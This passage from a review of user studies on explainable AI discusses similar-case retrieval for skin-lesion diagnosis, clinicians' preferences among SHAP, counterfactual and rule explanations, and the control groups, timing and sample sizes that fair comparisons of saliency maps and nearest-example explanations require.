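Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, asked one experienced dermatologist and eight residents to each diagnose 100 images of skin lesions, choosing among seven classes. A day later, the doctors diagnosed the same images again, now rotated and accompanied by the six most similar images from a labelled collection. Average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%.

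The search worked like ExMatchina, the tool by Jeyakumar and colleagues. Gassner and colleagues also used saliency maps, but only to improve the search, and the doctors never saw them. They trained a network to classify lesions, computed a gradient map for each image, and trained the network again with the map as an extra input alongside the red, green and blue channels. The average share of the six neighbours with the correct label rose from 65% to 81%.

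Across 900 diagnoses, doctors corrected 224 mistakes and changed 20 right answers to wrong ones, which raised their accuracy by 22.7 percentage points. They missed 14 of 64 melanomas after seeing the neighbours, compared with 21 before. They also mistook 81 other lesions for melanoma, down from 171, which could spare patients unnecessary surgery.

The labels could explain much of this gain. Each neighbour came with its true diagnosis, and the most common label among the six was right 89.2% of the time. A doctor who ignored the pictures and copied that label would have beaten the group's average of 84.9%. Only two of the nine doctors scored above 89.2%. The doctors did not simply copy the label, since they would then have scored higher, but the study doesn't show how much they gained from comparing the pictures. Showing another group the most common label without any pictures would have helped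 measure this.

Seeing the same lesions twice may have helped a little, but it is unlikely to explain a 23-point gain in a day. The larger uncertainty is whether the gain would carry over to another clinic, because the test lesions and their neighbours came from the same collection. A lesion photographed with different equipment might have less similar neighbours.

The question in this study also differed from the one in the 2020 vote. The doctors saw no separate AI prediction for the images to explain, so they could use the neighbours simply as reference cases.

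### What clinicians say they prefer

Two recent studies asked clinicians about several kinds of explanation, and attribution did best in both. Neither study included similar cases among the explanations, and both used patient records instead of images shown directly to the clinicians.

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) tested ten clinicians, five in emergency medicine and five in infectious diseases. Each judged ten COVID-19 patients whom a model had assigned to hospital or home care. For every patient, they saw SHAP scores, a small decision tree from a method called AraucanaXAI, and the output of a Bayesian network, a separate model that links the variables by probabilities. They rated how understandable each explanation was and how much it helped them decide, then chose the most suitable one.

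Ud Din and colleagues report that SHAP received 58% of these choices, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three options. Bergomi and colleagues attribute this preference to SHAP's simplicity. But clinicians who rated the same patients did not agree closely, so a hospital could not assume that one display would suit everyone.

The clinicians agreed with the model 86% of the time on average, although half of its predictions were wrong. Even if they accepted every right prediction, they must have accepted 72% of the wrong ones. The wrong predictions came after the right ones, so the clinicians may already have learned to trust the model.

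Every participant saw all three explanations for every patient, and no group saw the prediction alone, so the result doesn't show that SHAP caused over-reliance, as Ud Din and colleagues imply it did. The study counted a prediction as wrong when it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, and some of those decisions may have been debatable.

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) asked 39 nurses and physicians about a network that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Each participant saw three explanations for each of five synthetic patients. One was an attribution display from Integrated Gradients. Another was a counterfactual, which replaced some of the patient's measurements so that the predicted risk fell below a threshold. The third was a rule from Anchor, which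 listed conditions that kept the risk high.

Participants rated their agreement with statements about trust and understanding on a scale from −2 to +2. They also listed the five features they thought best showed the patient was at high risk, and could change the list after each explanation. The last column gives the average number of features whose rank they changed.

| Explanation | Increased trust in the model | Increased understanding of the model | Understood the explanation | Features re-ranked |
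|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Counterfactual | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Rule | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Attribution did significantly better on all four measures, but the differences were small. When participants rated each kind of explanation again after the five patients, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant. Eighteen of the 39 participants wanted to see several kinds together.

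The re-ranking task also favoured attribution. Participants were listing five important features, and the attribution display always included the five with the largest scores, so they could copy these into their answer. A counterfactual or a rule might include only two or three features. The study doesn't show whether the new lists were better, and the researchers couldn't test over-reliance because they had designed all five patients to look high-risk, as the model predicted.

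Brown and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize attribution, but participants in the review's largest experiment preferred counterfactuals to saliency maps. The two results are compatible, because lay people looking at an altered medical image have a very different task from nurses reading altered heart-rate and blood-pressure curves. Together, though, the results make it hard to defend any general ranking of explanation types for medicine.

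### Other patients' data and rare conditions

A heatmap uses only the image of the patient being treated, but showing a similar case exposes another patient's data, as Jeyakumar and colleagues warned. Gassner and colleagues avoided this problem by using a public collection of 10,015 images, which needed no ethics approval. A hospital searching its own records would have to decide who may see them and what information to remove first.

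Removing the patient's name may be enough to anonymise a close-up of a mole, but not every kind of image. One tool in Ud Din and colleagues' review recognises genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. Its nearest training examples would be other patients' faces, and blurring them would remove the features the doctor needs to compare.

Other explanations can also reveal patient data. The counterfactuals in Brown and colleagues' study used replacement measurements from patients in the training data, so a nurse might see part of another patient's heart-rate record. Generated images avoid showing a particular case directly, but they don't give the doctor a real patient with a confirmed diagnosis to compare with.

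Rare conditions make this trade-off harder. A patient with a rare disease is easier to identify, and there are fewer similar cases to show. If a collection contains only two cases of a disease, a search for six neighbours must return at least four patients with something else. The most common label among the six may then be wrong even if the search finds both cases. If the disease is missing from the collection, all six neighbours will have the wrong diagnosis.

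How distinctive a disease looks also affects how often its nearest neighbours have the correct label. In Gassner and colleagues' collection, dermatofibromas, which are harmless skin growths, made up about 1% of the images, yet 98% of their six nearest neighbours had the correct label. That figure is probably based on only about ten test images. A class combining actinic keratosis, Bowen disease and squamous cell carcinoma was about twice as common, but only 56% of its neighbours had the correct label. The researchers suggest that its few images looked too much like harmless conditions such as solar lentigo (age spots). A doctor who relied on those neighbours could mistake a skin cancer for an age spot.

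## What a fair comparison has to control

Most comparisons of explanations, like the study of skin lesions, lack a control group that could show what caused the result. The same kind of explanation can rank first or last depending on the question asked, the control groups, how often the classifier is wrong and how long people look.

### The question people answer

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) kept the explanations nearly the same but changed the task, and the type of explanation people preferred also changed. Mechanical Turk workers saw photographs of meals, and an AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The explanation was either four photographs of meals the AI treated as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

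In one experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the other, people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation with explanations. Everyone who saw explanations saw both kinds, in separate halves of the session.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred explanation | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredient lists (63%) |
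| More trusted explanation | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredient lists (65%) |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 40% with meals, 41% with lists | 63% with meals, 48% with lists |

The people judging meals preferred the lists but caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with them. When the AI was right, the kind of explanation made no significant difference. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the lists took more effort to check, so people who could decide without checking them accepted the AI's recommendation. In the prediction task, where people had to study the explanations, 61% said the lists required more thinking.

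The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so the study is a convincing warning about method. It is weaker evidence about nearest training examples, because the AI was simulated and the researchers designed its explanations. When the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, the photographs of fries revealed the mistake. A real search returns whatever training images are closest, and for dog breeds these often made a wrong label more convincing.

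The prediction task may also have misled participants. The AI was right 75% of the time and participants knew the true answer, so they could have scored 75% by always predicting that the AI would give it. With either kind of explanation, they averaged 64%.

In a third study, 11 people thought aloud while judging meals, and eight preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as in the prediction task. Buçinca and colleagues think talking made participants examine the explanations more closely. But a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 23% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence.

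Questions about preference should name a purpose, because participants may prefer to see one explanation but find another more helpful for noticing a mistake. The 2020 reviewers were right to ask what participants thought "better" meant.

### When ratings match performance

Ratings don't always mislead. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues hid most of each photograph and showed only the regions that a map ranked highest. In two experiments, people classified what remained, and in a third, people rated the same maps. Some regions came from Grad-CAM, some came from XRAI (a method that scores connected regions), and others were regions that people had looked at or drawn by hand.

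People classified indoor scenes and landscapes easily with Grad-CAM but had trouble with objects, while the reverse was true with XRAI. The ratings followed the same pattern.

One likely reason for the agreement is that people can tell when they don't recognise what is left of a photograph. Someone who accepts an AI's mistake gets no such signal. If so, ratings are good evidence of whether an explanation is recognisable but poor evidence of whether it protects people from errors. The two studies differ in too many ways to settle this, but earlier results are consistent with it. In the study of ChatGPT detectors, LIME got the best ratings although people's predictions became worse, and ophthalmologists often understood less than they thought. Buçinca and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading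 explanations hid the bias.

The choice of images can also determine in advance which method wins. The experiments by Müller and colleagues show that a study using only landscapes would favour Grad-CAM, while one using only objects would favour XRAI. Researchers should therefore include several kinds of image and report the results for each.

### Baselines and dummy explanations

Without a group that sees no explanation, a study can only show which explanation did better, and both may have done harm. In the food study, people were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendation alone, and 74% with an explanation as well. Without the recommendation-only group, readers might have credited the explanations with all 28 percentage points instead of 6. Even the 6 points are uncertain, because the recommendation-only group had 19 people and the significance test treated each person's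 24 answers as independent.

A study of nearest training examples also needs a control group that sees random images of the same class while deciding. The 2021 study by Nguyen and colleagues had no such group. If both groups see the same number of images at the same size, any advantage of the nearest images over the random ones comes from their closeness to the input.

For saliency maps, the matching control is a dummy heatmap made without the classifier, such as the salient-object heatmap in the same study. The dummy should have the same visual style as the real map. If Grad-CAM gives a soft blob and the dummy gives a sharp outline, people may respond to the difference in style. Researchers can blur the dummy to the same coarseness as the real map and make it cover the same area.

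### How often the classifier is wrong

As with the dog breeds, the better explanation can depend on how often the classifier is wrong. In the food study, the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. On those questions, people were 15 points more accurate with similar meals than with the lists, but on the rest they were 3 points more accurate with the lists (81% compared with 78%). Taken at face value, these figures mean that similar meals give higher overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than 15/(15 + 3), or about 83%, of the time, and many classifiers are right more often than that.

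Reporting participants' accuracy separately for right and wrong predictions removes most of this problem, because readers can then work out the result for their own classifier. But participants' answers may depend on the share of wrong predictions, since people who see many mistakes probably become more careful. Researchers could tell every group this share in advance.

The order of right and wrong predictions also matters. Buçinca and colleagues put the mistakes at the same six positions for everyone, three in each half of the session, so that on average neither kind of explanation had its mistakes earlier. This is better than showing all the right predictions first, as in the study of clinicians and COVID-19 patients. But each person saw only three mistakes with each kind of explanation, too few to say much about any individual.

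### Practice, time and the number of pictures

Studies that give participants no practice favour explanations people already know how to read. People can understand a photograph without instructions, but lay people used SHAP much better after talking to a chatbot about it. Every group should therefore practise until its scores level off. The practice should include feedback and some cases that the classifier gets wrong.

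Drawing style can have a similar effect. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes a survey whose pilot participants were confused because each method's software drew its maps differently. The student running the survey, Zofia Frackowiak, redrew all the maps in one format before the main study.

Time is harder to equalise. Without a time limit, an explanation with more to look at may help by keeping people on the photograph longer. A short limit favours heatmaps, because people can take them in faster than three new photographs or two hotel reviews. A sensible compromise is to make everyone wait a few seconds before answering, set a generous limit, and report how long each group took. Every group with an explanation should also see the same number of pictures.

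### One explanation per person or several

Giving each person several kinds of explanation cancels out differences in skill between people, but what they learn from one kind affects how they use the next. Someone who has seen that the nearest examples all have blue water behind them will look for water in the heatmaps. Alternating the order, as in the food study, spreads this effect evenly between the explanations but doesn't remove it. Showing several explanations of the same prediction together is worse, because nobody can tell which one changed the person's decision.

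When measuring performance and understanding, it is safer to show each participant only one kind of explanation. Participants must see at least two kinds to state a preference, so the preference question should come last.

### How many people a study needs

The ImageNet result from 2021 shows what this costs. The effect size is the difference between the averages for nearest examples and Grad-CAM, divided by their pooled standard deviation:

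$$d=\frac{76.08-72.58}{\sqrt{(5.86^2+8.11^2)/2}}=\frac{3.50}{7.08}\approx 0.495$$

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. The normal distribution gives 1.96 for that significance level and 0.84 for 80% power, so each group needs

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}=\frac{15.68}{0.245}\approx 64$$

The 2021 study had about 32 people per group. With groups of that size and an effect size of 0.495, the expected test statistic is $0.495\times\sqrt{32/2}=1.98$, almost exactly the 1.96 needed for significance. Random variation would make about half of such studies miss significance, so a repeat that found no significant effect would hardly count against the original.

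A study this small also tends to overestimate the differences it detects. Even if the true difference is 2 points, the result is significant only if the observed difference is at least about 3.5. Detecting a true difference of 2 points would take about 196 people per group. Comparing all five groups with each other, with a strict correction for the ten pairs, would take about 109 per group even for the larger difference.

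Asking more questions can partly make up for having fewer people. Each person in the 2021 study answered 30 scored questions, and at 74% accuracy, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.74\times 0.26/30}$, or 8 points. The actual scores varied by about that much, so people probably differed little in skill. Doubling the questions could therefore roughly halve the number of people needed, provided they didn't get tired. For the same reason, giving each person both explanations would reduce the number of people needed but not the total number of answers. The study would need about 64 people in total, each answering 60 questions.

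### Four user studies from 2026

Four recent papers with user studies show how much of this researchers do in practice, though they are not a representative sample. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) tested heatmaps built from simple shapes such as circles and rectangles. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared gradient maps from differently trained networks. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) tested maps of named parts such as "yellow beak". The fourth is the animal survey that Stefanowski describes.

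| Study | Participants | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Prabhakaran and colleagues | 43 people from 7 countries | Named the object in a mostly hidden photograph, then chose the clearest heatmap |
| Bhusal and colleagues | 65 graduate students with computer vision experience | Rated maps for sufficient information and trust, then chose the most comprehensible |
| Elisha and colleagues | 58 people | Matched a highlighted part to one of five candidate concepts |
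| Stefanowski | 148 students and research staff | Chose up to two best explanations for each photograph |

None of the four papers reports a group that saw nearest training examples or a group that saw no explanation. Two of them, *MorphoSHAP* and *ConEx*, used tasks with correct answers, but neither task involved predicting the network's output or catching its mistakes.

Prabhakaran and colleagues controlled how much people could see by leaving the same area of the photograph visible for every method, although their own method set the size of that area. People named 91.7% of the objects correctly with Grad-CAM and 89.7% with MorphoSHAP, a negligible difference with a little over 200 trials per method. Yet MorphoSHAP got 60.1% of the preferences and Grad-CAM 15.2%. The instructions to avoid maps that were too broad may have contributed to this gap, since Grad-CAM's maps are usually broad.

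In the study by Bhusal and colleagues, 58% of participants found the maps from the specially trained and smoothed network the most comprehensible, and 15% chose those from the ordinary network. Participants also trusted the smoothed network's classifications more (3.14 out of 5, compared with 2.02). But the smoothed network was less accurate on normal images. On CIFAR-10, one of the two datasets in the user study, it was right 80.8% of the time, compared with 90.9% for the ordinary network. It resisted adversarial images far better, but participants couldn't learn about either difference from the maps, so their trust was a response to how the maps looked.

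Elisha and colleagues compared their method, ConEx, only with two other concept methods. Participants found the right match 72.13% of the time with ConEx, and 58.47% and 34.32% of the time with the others. This shows that participants could recognise the concepts, which is a useful first step. They could select up to three of the five candidates, so these scores can't be compared with the 20% expected from a single random guess.

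In the animal survey, ProtoPNet got 1,045 points, compared with 763 and 643 for two other methods. People who had used explanation methods before favoured ProtoPNet more strongly, while those who hadn't preferred ACE, a method that looks for recurring concepts. A different mix of participants could therefore have changed the winner. The survey also asked which body parts should matter for recognising each animal, and some of the votes followed those expectations. For example, ProtoPNet's score was associated with expecting stripes to matter for tigers and zebras. This matches what the reviewers suspected in 2020, that people vote for explanations they already agree with. Stefanowski concludes that simple satisfaction questionnaires are not enough.

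### A design that separates preference, understanding and performance

A better study could train one classifier on photographs of ten bird species, two of which nearly always appear over water, so that the network learns to rely partly on the background. Participants would then have this reliance to discover, and the researchers would know what a faithful explanation should show.

Each person would join one of five groups and see the photograph, the network's label and the following:

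| Group | Shown beside the photograph |
|---|---|
| Label only | A plain second copy |
| Random images | A plain copy and three random training images of the predicted species |
| Nearest images | A plain copy and the three nearest training images of that species |
| Grad-CAM | A copy with a Grad-CAM heatmap and three random images |
| Dummy heatmap | A copy with a heatmap made without the classifier and three random images |

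The last four groups see the same number of pictures. Comparing the nearest images with random ones shows whether closeness to the input helps, and comparing Grad-CAM with the dummy shows whether information about the network helps. The study would also compare random images with the label alone, and nearest images with Grad-CAM. After correcting for these four planned comparisons, it would need about 92 people per group, or 460 in all, to detect an effect of the size found in 2021.

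After ten practice questions with feedback, the session has three parts.

1. **Performance.** Participants judge whether the network's label is right for 40 photographs, half of them mislabelled, with 5 to 30 seconds for each. The researchers report right and wrong labels separately. With 20 wrong labels per person, the study could detect a difference of 5 or 6 points in how many people reject.
2. **Understanding.** Participants see 20 new photographs without labels or explanations and predict which of two species the network will choose. The network is wrong on half of them.
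3. **Preference.** Participants compare nearest images, Grad-CAM and the dummy heatmap, two at a time, for ten further predictions, half of them wrong. They say which explanation they would rather have and, separately, which would better help them notice a mistake.

The label-only group's votes show first impressions, and the other groups' votes show whether using an explanation changes those impressions. If people vote for the nearest images but judge labels no better with them than with random images, they like seeing the species, but the network's measure of similarity doesn't help them judge. If they choose the dummy heatmap as often as Grad-CAM, their preference has little to do with how the network reached its label.

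The session would take about half an hour. At Jeyakumar and colleagues' rate of $15 an hour, paying 460 people would cost about $3,450 before the recruitment site's fees.
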